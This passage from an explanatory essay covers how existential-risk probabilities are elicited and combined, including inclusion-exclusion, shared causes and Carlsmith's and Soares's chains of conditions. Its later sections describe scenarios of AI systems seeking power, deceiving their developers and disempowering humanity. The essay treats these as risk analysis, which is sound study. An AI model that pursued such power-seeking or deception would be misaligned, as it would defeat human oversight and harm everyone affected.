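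Hill worried about the opposite mistake, in which planners divide up the search area and forget that the person may be outside it. He says long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the area and the planners have not extended the search soon enough. Planners raise the probability that the person is outside the area each time a search fails, but it takes longer to become substantial if they start from a very low figure. In a fault tree for extinction, the residual branch corresponds to everywhere outside the search area.

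Political experts have made similar errors. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through branching scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Considering many possibilities in detail led them to assign probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among those he called foxes, who draw on many different ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. The foxes had generally been the better forecasters, but the openness to other possibilities that helped them elsewhere could mislead them in a scenario exercise.

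### Lists that lower an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Some students saw the question without an example, while others saw it with a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an unlikely one (horses). The average answer was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical one, and 45% with an unlikely one. Students who had only memorised the examples beforehand gave answers of about 55%, so an example seemed to matter only when it was part of the question.

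Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, in which typical examples made no difference to the estimates and atypical ones lowered them. The researchers proposed that people understand a category through its typical members, but think about unusual members instead when a question names them. Support theory in its original form can't explain the lower estimates, because it allows a list of examples to add support for an event but never to reduce it.

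The variety of the examples also affects estimates. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 people. In one question, some participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month, while others saw Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. Overall, the more varied examples produced higher estimates, although both versions of each question covered the same event.

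Attaching a probability to each cause can also make the total seem smaller. In one experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told every participant that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea, a second about seven kinds, and a third about the same seven with their individual probabilities, such as 8%, which added up to 58%. Participants marked how likely the infection seemed on an unnumbered scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. The average scores were 56 for one kind, 61 for seven kinds, and 48 for seven kinds with probabilities.

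In another experiment, adding a second cause with a probability of 0.001% to one of 70% made a side effect seem less likely, even though it slightly raised the true probability. Karmarkar and Kupor think people who see small probabilities combine them in a way closer to averaging than to adding. Their participants reacted to a stated probability, so the result applies more directly to readers of a risk report than to experts making their own estimates.

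None of these experiments was about extinction, but they suggest that the length of a risk list is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose an author splits "engineered pandemic" into accidental release, terrorism and war. Experts who judge the three separately may give a higher combined probability than they gave to the single entry, without learning of any new danger. If the author names only strange causes, such as a nearby exploding star, readers may judge extinction less likely than if the author had named none. Readers who see a small probability beside every entry may also worry less than readers who see only the total.

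### Totals and causes in the persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, brought together experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes the median estimates for extinction by 2100:

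| Group | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The superforecasters' figures of 1% and 0.38% are medians (the middle answers when everyone's are in order), and medians don't have to add up. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that superforecasters gave all other causes 0.62%. Suppose three forecasters consider two causes that can't both occur. One gives 6% to the first cause and 0% to the second, another does the reverse, and the third gives 1% to each. The median for each cause is 1%, so the medians sum to 2%. But the forecasters' totals are 6%, 6% and 2%, so the median total is 6%, even though each forecaster's answers are consistent. To find errors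 like those of Hill's planners, an analyst has to add up each person's answers separately.

Means do add up, but a few high answers can dominate them. If 99 people say one in a million and one person says 10%, the mean is about 0.1%, a thousand times what almost everyone believes.

The last row of the table comes from a follow-up survey by the institute. Participants saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median estimate of extinction from any cause fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, so at least one of those figures must be badly wrong. titotal blames *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number that someone already has in mind. The phrase "1 in X" may suggest lottery odds, while percentages may suggest numbers between 1 and 100. The follow-up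 changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which had more effect.

In every row, the median for AI was between 38% and 50% of the median for all causes, although the totals differed enormously. A ratio of two medians may not describe any one person's view, but the pattern suggests that people may be better at estimating AI's share of the danger than its total size.

### How far experts disagree

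A median also doesn't show how much a group disagrees. In a survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate partly because they have no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is smaller than the world's population and larger than a tiny state's, which limits how wrong even a poor guess can be. A forecaster has no similar bounds for judging whether the chance of a remote danger is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

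Misplaced modesty can push estimates up. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

More data may not help if it covers much smaller events. titotal took a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended its trend to an attack that kills everyone on Earth, and got a chance of three in a billion over 50 years, an estimate he does not take seriously himself. The trend had held over about a thousandfold range in deaths, and he had to extend it by another factor of ten million. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

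titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are too uncertain to be informative. That is too strong for questions that need only a rough answer. In the earlier example of emergency food production, estimates of 1% and 10% supported the same decision because both were above the level at which the spending was worthwhile. But a range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 extends far on both sides of almost any threshold, and taking its median would not tell a government whom to believe.

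### An elicitation procedure

*Elicitation* means getting experts to state their judgements as numbers. The procedure below uses the fault tree's endpoint, human extinction by 1 January 2101. It can reveal inconsistencies, but it can't show that a consistent answer is accurate. Each expert should answer alone, because experts who hear a prominent colleague's figure may repeat it.

1. **Ask for the total first.** The expert estimates the probability of extinction before seeing a list of causes, and states it both as a percentage and as "1 in X". To reduce anchoring, the analyst provides examples across a wide range, such as a coin toss, a giant eruption at Yellowstone and a death by lightning. Suppose the expert answers 2%, or 1 in 50.

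2. **Ask for the parts.** The expert then gives 0.5% to famine under a darkened sky, 1.5% to a pandemic and 1.5% to destruction by AI systems. Under the first-match rule, the analyst can add these probabilities. Before giving each figure, the expert estimates how likely the branch's first event is, and then how likely the later steps are if it happens.

3. **Include "other".** Hill suggests that planners consider how the person might have left the search area before they divide it up. The expert can similarly spend a few minutes on what might belong in the residual branch before giving it a number. Here they give it 0.5%.

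4. **Reconcile the answers.** The parts add up to 4%, twice the first total. The analyst could halve every part, but that would assume the expert had overestimated them all equally. It is better to go back over the reasons. The expert might realise that 1.5% was the chance of a pandemic that killed most people, and lower the figure for extinction to 0.2%. They might also realise that their first total had overlooked famine. If they are satisfied with the other parts, the total becomes 2.7%. As a final check, the analyst points out that these figures make AI responsible for more than half of the cases in which humanity dies out. An expert who doesn't believe that has to change something.

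5. **Vary the grouping.** The analyst gives other experts a different list, because the first group would remember their answers. One list might divide AI into several branches and combine everything else, while another might sort the cases by who intended the killing, as Critch and Tsimerman do. Some experts should start with the parts, in case the first total influenced the later answers. Others should consider how humanity might survive before they consider how it might die out, a version of Hill's suggestion that half of a planning team unpack each possibility. If similar groups of experts give a median total of 3% with one list and 9% with another, the analyst should report both figures and show the lists that produced them.

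## Combine the probabilities of overlapping scenarios

The expert in the elicitation example could add the probabilities for famine, pandemic and AI because the first-match rule assigned each case of extinction to only one branch. Scenarios that different people wrote for different purposes have no such rule, so one disaster may fit several of them. Adding their probabilities then counts that disaster more than once, and the total is too high. To correct it, an analyst has to know how likely the scenarios are to occur together.

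It may seem odd that two extinction scenarios could both occur, since humanity can die out only once. If a nuclear war kills everyone in 2060, no pandemic can do so in 2080. The answer depends on which of two questions the expert is answering:

- How likely is it that a pandemic will be what kills everyone?
- How likely is it that a pandemic would kill everyone by 2100 if nothing else did so first?

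If every extinction has one cause, the probabilities that each cause brings about extinction add up to the total. The probabilities that each cause would be enough on its own can't simply be added, because the same century might contain a war and a pandemic that would each have been enough. In the examples below, a scenario occurs if its events would be enough on their own to reach the endpoint, even if another scenario reaches it first.

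### Inclusion–exclusion

Take two scenarios, A and B. As with the war and the eruption, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the analyst subtracts it once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For three scenarios, treat "A or B" as a single event and apply the same rule to it and C:

P(A or B or C) = P(A or B) + P(C) − P((A or B) and C)

The last term is the probability that C occurs together with A, with B, or with both. By the same rule again, this equals P(A and C) + P(B and C) − P(A and B and C). Putting everything together gives:

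P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

The final term adds back the cases in which all three scenarios occur, because adding the single probabilities counts those cases three times and subtracting the pairs removes them three times. This is the *inclusion–exclusion* rule. With more scenarios, the signs keep alternating, so the probabilities of four scenarios occurring together are subtracted, those of five are added, and so on.

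The rule is exact no matter how the scenarios are related, but it soon requires more probabilities than anyone can estimate. Three scenarios require seven, five require 31, and ten require 1,023.

### Limits when the overlap is unknown

Even without any information about overlap, the analyst can say something about the total. The chance that at least one scenario occurs can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one. It also can't be higher than the sum, which is correct only when there is no overlap, or higher than 100%:

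largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the sum or 1, whichever is smaller

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives equivalent limits for expected losses. It recommends using the sum when the overlap is unknown, because the sum can't understate the risk.

The same framework gives limits for the chance that two safeguards both fail. If one has a 10% chance of failing and the other 20%, the chance that both fail is between 0% and 10%. It would be 2% if the failures were independent, but *R-BED* rules out assuming independence without evidence. The cautious assumption is that the failures never coincide if either one would be enough for disaster, which gives a risk of 30%. If disaster requires both, the cautious assumption is that they coincide as often as possible, which gives 10%, five times the figure under independence.

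Endpoints can overlap too. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that after a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all three of extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment is not simply the product of the chances of avoiding each. If those chances are 95%, 90% and 90%, their product is 77%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 75%, if no two endpoints ever coincide, to 90%, if they coincide as often as possible.

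### Five scenarios with a shared cause

Suppose each of five scenarios has a 10% probability and is sufficient for the endpoint. If they are mutually exclusive, their combined probability is 50%. If they are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, so the combined probability is 41.0%. If they always occur together, it is 10%.

These totals differ because the scenarios overlap by different amounts. Across 100 possible versions of the coming century, each of the five scenarios occurs in ten, making 50 occurrences altogether. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, at least one occurs in 50 of the versions. If they are independent, some coincide, so at least one occurs in only 41 versions on average. If they always coincide, all five occur in the same ten versions.

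Now add a shared cause, such as a lasting breakdown of cooperation between the great powers, with a probability of 20%. When the breakdown happens, each scenario has a 45% probability, and when it doesn't, each has 1.25%. The overall probability of each scenario is still 10%:

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10

Assume also that once we know whether the breakdown has happened, the scenarios are independent. The total then takes three steps:

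1. With the breakdown, the chance that none of the five occurs is 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, so the chance of at least one is 95.0%.
2. Without it, the chance that none occurs is 0.9875⁵, or 93.9%, so the chance of at least one is 6.1%.
3. Weighting the two results by the chance of each state gives 0.2 × 0.950 + 0.8 × 0.061, or 23.9%.

The 50 occurrences now fall in about 24 centuries, averaging just over two in each. If one scenario occurs, the chance of each of the others rises from 10% to about 41%, because the first is strong evidence that cooperation has broken down.

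The next table varies how strongly the scenarios depend on a shared cause. Each scenario has a 10% probability in every row, and the shared cause has a 20% probability in the rows that include it.

| Relation between the scenarios | Total for five | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 50% | 100% |
| Independent | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Weak shared cause (30% with it, 5% without) | 34.7% | 51.5% |
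| Strong shared cause (45% with it, 1.25% without) | 23.9% | 29.4% |
| Impossible without the cause (50% with it, 0% without) | 19.4% | 20.0% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Going from five scenarios to ten adds 24 percentage points to the probability of the endpoint if the scenarios are independent, but only 5.5 with the strong shared cause. Most of those 5.5 points come from centuries without the breakdown. When the breakdown happens, the first five scenarios already make the endpoint almost certain, so five more can add very little. A new scenario therefore adds most if it could happen without the causes the others depend on.

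If the individual probabilities are fixed, a shared cause lowers the total. But discovering a shared cause can raise the individual probabilities, and the total with them. An analyst who overlooked the possibility of a breakdown might give each scenario 1.25%, for a total of 6.1%. Learning that a breakdown has a 20% chance would raise each scenario to 10% and the total to 23.9%. That total is low only compared with the total for five independent scenarios at 10% each.

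A shared cause also makes it more likely that several disasters happen at once. The chance that all five scenarios occur rises from 0.001% under independence to 0.37% with the strong shared cause. This increase matters little if any one of them would end humanity, but much more if people could survive one and not several. The economists Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) study a related problem for ordinary disasters in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They extend earlier work that assumed independent risks, and derive conditions under which more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic. In the earlier example of war, eruption and food stores, a positive correlation would lower the risk of famine if either event were enough to cause it, and raise the risk if famine required both.

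Checking scenarios two at a time may not show whether dependence raises or lowers the total probability. Suppose three scenarios have a 10% probability each, all three occur together 1.1% of the time, and exactly two never occur together. Each pair then occurs together slightly more often than the 1% expected if the scenarios were independent. Yet the probability of at least one scenario is 27.8%, higher than the 27.1% for independent scenarios, because all the overlaps fall in the same 1.1% of cases. A single shared cause that makes every scenario more likely can't have this effect, but more complicated relations can.

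### Why scenarios can't be both independent and mutually exclusive

*We made a map of the Doom Debate* (Herrington et al., 2026) presents an online tool for comparing people's views on existential risk from AI. The tool sorts possible worlds into a tree. The first split separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from those in which it doesn't. Later splits depend on whether the danger comes from one AI system or several, whether a single dangerous system has an internal model of the catastrophe, and whether that system expects the catastrophe to happen. Herrington and colleagues describe the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive.

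Two events that are each possible can't be both mutually exclusive and independent. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the probability that both happen is zero. If they are independent, that probability is P(A) × P(B), which is zero only if one of them has no chance of happening.

The project may be using "independent" loosely, to mean that the branches are distinct. It explains that raising the probability of one branch lowers the others at the same level, and that 100% for one means 0% for the rest, so the branches are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. The tool's arithmetic also doesn't require independence. If a user gives 60% to worlds in which AI makes catastrophe more likely and 40% to the rest, with a 20% chance of catastrophe in the first group and 2% in the second, the total chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 12.8%. When the tool combines ranges, "independent" has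 a different meaning and describes a user's uncertainty about separate inputs.

Confusing mutual exclusivity with independence makes little difference when the probabilities are small. With five scenarios at 1% each, the probability that at least one occurs is 5% if they are mutually exclusive and 4.9% if they are independent. But dependence can still matter a lot. If the five always occurred together, the probability would be only 1%, so the sum can be far from the truth even when it is close to the figure for independence.

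*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating existential risks as nearly independent so that they can ask which is the biggest and study each one separately. Its examples include *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much each hazard contributes. *A critique of The Precipice* doubts many of those estimates but praises the book's mathematical treatment of how risks combine. Both the criticism and the praise could be right, because a sound formula can't make up for estimates that leave out how the risks depend on each other. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord offered his figures as the right order of magnitude. For a short list of risks, an error about dependence may be smaller than an order of magnitude, but it becomes more serious as the list grows.

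To find out how two scenarios are related, an analyst can ask an expert, "If you learned that A was going to occur, what probability would you give B?" An expert who answers zero thinks the scenarios are mutually exclusive, and one who gives the same probability as they did without that information thinks they are independent. An expert who gives a higher probability thinks they tend to occur together. The analyst should then ask why, because the two may share a cause that also affects other scenarios on the list.

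### Four ways to deal with the overlap

An analyst can remove the overlap by changing what each probability refers to, or keep the overlap and model its source. The first three methods below remove it.

Five scenarios can occur in 32 combinations, including the one in which none occurs. These combinations form a partition. They don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added, but few experts could estimate all 32. It is usually easier to partition by possible states of the world, as Herrington and colleagues do, and ask experts for the probability of catastrophe in each state.

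Cases can form a partition even when their causes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki describe four pathways for AI: misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition. They say the pathways are not mutually exclusive and don't assume they are independent. Competition may weaken safeguards, for instance, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. They don't combine the four into one probability, because that would require an account of the overlap. Their equation for existential risk avoids this problem by separating cases with a specified catastrophe from cases without it, which can't overlap even if the same pathways contribute to both.

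Drawing the boundaries between scenarios is the difficult part. Herrington and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate worlds in which AI makes matters worse from the rest. Some readers also objected that the tree left out what they cared about, such as how hard alignment is or whether governments agree to a ban. Even a correct partition can depend on questions that an expert has no good way to answer. But trying to cover everything can reveal neglected scenarios. While building the tree, the team noticed that they had hardly considered disasters caused by the mistakes of powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems.

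**Use a first-match rule.** This keeps the original scenarios but counts each case only under the first one that fits. For the five scenarios above, the rule gives these figures:

| Place in the list | Independent | Strong shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Second | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| Third | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| Fourth | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Fifth | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Total | 41.0% | 23.9% |

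As with the taxonomy of omnicide, the order of the scenarios changes the parts but not the total. All five scenarios are equally likely, but with the shared cause, the first scenario's part is more than five times as large as the last's. The parts are therefore a poor basis for comparing scenarios unless the analyst publishes the results for several orders.

**One method assigns the catastrophe to its first sufficient cause.** The causes are ordered by when they would occur. If a war would have killed everyone by 2060 and a pandemic would have done so by 2080, the method attributes the extinction to the war. If the five scenarios also have the same pattern of timing, they split the total equally, and each one's share is 8.2% under independence and 4.8% with the strong shared cause. These shares answer the first of the two questions about the pandemic, which asks what will actually kill everyone.

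The method is hard to apply when a catastrophe has no single sufficient cause. For example, a war might kill most people, and a pathogen might then kill the scattered survivors, who could have withstood it in better times. Neither the war nor the pathogen would have been enough alone, so the analyst needs a category for combinations. The method also doesn't specify how far back to trace the cause. If an AI system's false warning starts the war, one analyst may name the war as the cause and another may name AI. Both choices are defensible, but the analysts can't compare their figures until they use the same rule.

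A scenario's share can also change when nothing about that scenario has changed. If experts come to think that a war is likely to happen earlier, they should lower the share for a later pandemic, even if their view of pathogens is the same, because the war is now more likely to come first.

To model the shared cause, the analyst asks for its probability, then for the probability of each scenario with and without it. In the example, where all five scenarios are alike, this takes 3 numbers instead of 31. If the five scenarios differed, it would take 11.

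It may be tempting to ask only for the overlap between pairs and ignore the larger groups. That works well for independent scenarios but badly for scenarios with a strong shared cause:

| Last terms included | Result if independent | Result with the strong shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Single scenarios | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pairs | 40.0% | 9.4% |
| Threes | 41.0% | 27.6% |
| Fours | 41.0% | 23.5% |
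| All five | 41.0% | 23.9% |

With the shared cause, an analyst who accounted only for overlaps between pairs would get 9.4%. This is impossible because the combined probability can't be lower than the 10% probability of each scenario alone. Overlaps among larger groups matter because the breakdown tends to cause several scenarios at once.

Modelling the cause also gives people something definite to argue about, such as whether a breakdown would raise the chance of an engineered pandemic to 45% or only to 30%. The earlier table shows how far such a disagreement could move the total. But the model assumes that the breakdown explains all of the dependence between the scenarios. If economic collapse also made every scenario more likely, whether or not the great powers were cooperating, the scenarios would coincide more often than the model implies, and the total would be lower than 23.9% for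 the same individual probabilities.

Modelling the cause is the best way to find the total when the analyst has a good idea of what connects the scenarios. For comparing causes of death, the first-sufficient-cause rule is easier to interpret than a list in arbitrary order. If the experts know too little about the connections to use either method, reporting the limits, 10% to 50% in this example, is more honest than assuming independence to get a single number.

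### What surveys have asked

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses. It is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how hard it is to separate scenarios by definition. The questionnaire told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

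- **"Superintelligence":** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these later fail catastrophically together.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
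- **War:** people fight a war that causes an existential catastrophe, and the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors intentionally misuse AI and cause the catastrophe.

The survey also included an option for other scenarios. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". These are shares of the total probability of AI catastrophe, so they don't estimate how likely such a catastrophe is. A respondent who gave AI catastrophe a 10% chance and "other" a 20% share gave those other scenarios a 2% chance overall.

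The researchers tried to prevent some double counting. Their description of easy-to-measure goals excluded cases in which either of the first two scenarios also occurred, and their description of misuse excluded cases in a war that would not have happened without AI. These exclusions work like small first-match rules, but they don't cover every pair of scenarios. If someone deliberately built an AI system to be hostile to humanity and it took over the world, the case would fit both the "Superintelligence" scenario and misuse.

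In a 2023 comment, Clarke acknowledged that the scenarios overlap. A reader had used the answers to compare the importance of different kinds of safety research, and Clarke cited the overlap as one reason not to do this. He added that one kind of work could affect several scenarios, since better cooperation might make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. The reader replied that the overlap didn't seem large, especially between the first three scenarios and the last two. The published results can't settle this, because nobody asked respondents how often the scenarios would occur together.

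The means are weak evidence of whether the scenarios overlap. If the six options didn't overlap and every respondent had answered consistently for all of them, the means would add up to 100%. The five scenarios each had a mean between 15% and 18%, and "other" had a mean of 25%, so the sum was between 100% and 115%. Any excess could come from overlap, from the subadditivity that psychologists find in other lists, or from missing answers, because the researchers asked people to leave out any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

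Clarke also published the correlations between people's answers for different scenarios, which were mostly weak. A correlation between answers shows whether respondents who consider war likely also tend to consider misuse likely, but not whether war would make misuse more likely. Shares of a fixed total also tend to be negatively correlated, because a respondent who gives more to one scenario has less left for the others.

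The same caution applies to changes in opinion. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they first worked in the field. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that some may have done so because they came to expect another scenario to happen first, without finding the original argument any weaker.

In a later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This division helps explain why some people find a whole group of scenarios more believable than others do, but the survey provides no probabilities to combine.

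Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) do give probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but for a much less severe outcome. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations and governments took no further AI-specific measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the risks and more than 5% for the other six.

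Those figures add up to more than 200%, so the upper limit for the combined probability is 100%. The lower limit is the highest single figure, 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Treating the 24 risks as independent would give a combined probability of about 89% or more, but they are not independent. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts put another of the 24 risks, competition between developers or states, at 16.6%. The survey describes this competition as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, so it is at least partly a shared cause of the other risks. Adding it as a separate risk would count some of the same catastrophes twice.

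## Check the estimate against chains of conditions and survival stories

An analyst who has added up the ways AI could cause a catastrophe can check the total by listing what must go wrong for humanity to reach the endpoint, or what must go right for humanity to avoid it, and estimating the risk from that list. The probabilities of reaching and avoiding the endpoint have to add up to 100%. Yet one writer who listed what must go wrong put the risk at about 5%, and another who listed what must go right put it above 90%.

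Arithmetic may explain part of the difference. Both versions multiply a series of probabilities, and people are reluctant to call any single step almost certain. If six things must go wrong and an expert gives each a 70% chance, the risk is 12%. If six things must go right and the expert gives each a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 12% and the risk is 88%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked what would have to go wrong by 2070 for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe. His argument is about AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they model the world accurately enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

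| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Chance that the chain gets this far | Chance that it breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52.0% | 13.0% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
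| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Each probability in the second column assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith thinks the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third hold, for example, because developers would then probably be building systems that are unsafe but tempting to use. Multiplying the six figures gives the total:

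0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

The last column shows the same argument in reverse. Humanity avoids this particular catastrophe if the chain breaks at any premise, and the six chances of a break add up to 94.9%. Carlsmith also wrote a version in these terms and got about 95%. He had tried to keep his answers consistent across the versions, so the match is not independent support for the figure.

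The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power in any situation. He was less sure how hard it would be to build one that was safe in the situations it would actually meet, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems unless a system deceived its developers. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world might contain damage on that scale and correct its causes.

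He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%, so moderate disagreements about the premises can change the total by a factor of forty.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the premises. Treating the first two premises as certain would bring the estimate close to 10%, since the other four figures multiply to 9.9%. But it would also be a reason to reconsider those four. Carlsmith allowed for decades of progress in making AI safe when he gave the third premise 40%, and the earlier the AI systems arrive, the less time there is for that progress.

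### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The name can mislead, because the multiplication itself is correct. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the result is too low, either the probabilities are too low or some of the stages aren't really necessary.

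One cause is a failure to take the earlier stages into account. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and a catastrophe requires three separate failures. In a careless world each failure has a 90% chance, in a careful world each has a 10% chance, and within either world the failures are independent. Each failure then has an overall chance of 50%, and an expert who multiplies the three gets 12.5%. The correct figure is much higher:

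0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

As with the breakdown of great-power cooperation, one failure is evidence of the shared cause, in this case a careless world. The first failure raises the chance of the second to 82%, and the two together raise the chance of the third to 89%. Such figures are hard to estimate because of what Nordmann calls "plausibility squared."

Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%. An expert who never gives a stage more than 80% would get at most 26%, and dividing the event into more stages would lower the figure further.

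The remaining problem is that a catastrophe may not need every stage, which is why Carlsmith describes his estimate as a lower bound. For instance, a system without all three of his properties might still seek power, or someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition doesn't cover catastrophes caused by people misusing AI, because his argument is only about AI systems that seek power themselves.

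Carlsmith also tried to reduce the effect of the number of stages by merging his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%. He didn't expect this to remove the bias, because he had worked with the six-premise version for so long. Merging can also introduce the opposite error, since an expert who sees only three premises may overlook conditions that a catastrophe requires.

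He had other reasons to think his figure might be too high. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. His argument also describes a very specific future, and most predictions like that have turned out to be wrong. He tried to allow for both, though nobody could check how well he succeeded.

### Soares's list of things that must go right

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, wrote for readers who thought he was predicting a narrow and unlikely path to disaster. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. He thinks that avoiding disaster is the narrow path, because three broad conditions have to hold:

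- The state of the world has to allow someone to use AGI to make things go well, which includes enough international coordination and enough time.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment.
- The organisation that builds AGI has to function well enough to use that solution.

If all three conditions are necessary, failing any one is enough for disaster, which is why people call Soares's argument disjunctive. He thinks there is a more than 90% chance of ruin from misaligned AI alone within the lifetimes of people now alive. He expects that a humanity able to meet all three conditions would probably handle misuse as well.

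He anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If survival in the example of careful and careless worlds requires three successes, each with a 90% chance in a careful world and a 10% chance in a careless one, multiplying the overall chances gives a 12.5% probability of survival. The correct figure is again 36.5%. The mistake therefore overstates the risk as 87.5% instead of 63.5%, whereas in Carlsmith's form of the question it understated the risk.

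Soares agrees that his conditions are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others, so he accepts that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He also concedes that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

Invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose there is an 8% chance that humanity is highly competent, in which case it has a 99% chance of solving each problem. Otherwise it has a 20% chance of solving each.

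| Number of problems | Survival, if competence affects them all | Survival, if someone treats the problems as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 7.2% | About 2 in a million |

The limit Soares describes is only approximate. If a highly competent humanity had a 90% chance of solving each problem, the chance of surviving all ten would fall to 2.8%. Still, the estimate in this model depends much more on the 8% chance of high competence than on the number of problems. A critic who raised that chance to 50% and kept the original odds for the ten problems would get a 45% chance of survival.

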